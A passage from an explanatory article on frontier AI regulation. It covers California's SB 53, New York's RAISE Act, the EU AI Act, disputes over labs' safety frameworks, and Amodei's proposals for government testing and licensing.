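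SB 53 leaves labs to write most of their own frameworks, and loosely worded ones are easier to obey. In an early dispute over a framework's wording, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that it had complied, because the safeguards applied only if the model could also act on its own over long periods. The group interpreted the same passage differently. Before SB 53, OpenAI's interpretation would have been final.

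The law also protects safety staff who warn the authorities or their own managers about catastrophic risks. It may not cover the kind of communication Korbak described, because a private evaluator such as METR is neither an authority nor a manager.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, will impose similar duties from January 2027. Labs will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations.

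The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Labs must obey the act, but they can choose whether to sign a code of practice that sets out how they can comply. Meta refused to sign and complained of legal uncertainty, as it had when it stopped selling political ads in the EU. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. If the Commission moved as slowly as it did against X, it would not fine a lab under the act before 2028.

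A company legally required to publish a framework can still weaken its voluntary one. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge less than two months after SB 53 took effect. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had already published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. A lab with two documents can promise the public more than the law requires, but the extra promises may be no easier to enforce than before.

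None of these laws does what Amodei now asks of Congress. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) lists his proposals, which include compulsory testing by the government or by organisations it licenses, and evaluators inside each company with much the same access as employees. Under the proposals, the government could also block the training or release of a model whose safeguards had not kept pace with its abilities.

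Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause even when they obey the regulations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points, though he considers Anthropic's own standards far too low. Companies rarely ask for rules this strict. The rules would also bind Anthropic's competitors, which Anthropic says must happen before it can promise to stop. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of the frontier AI bills before it.
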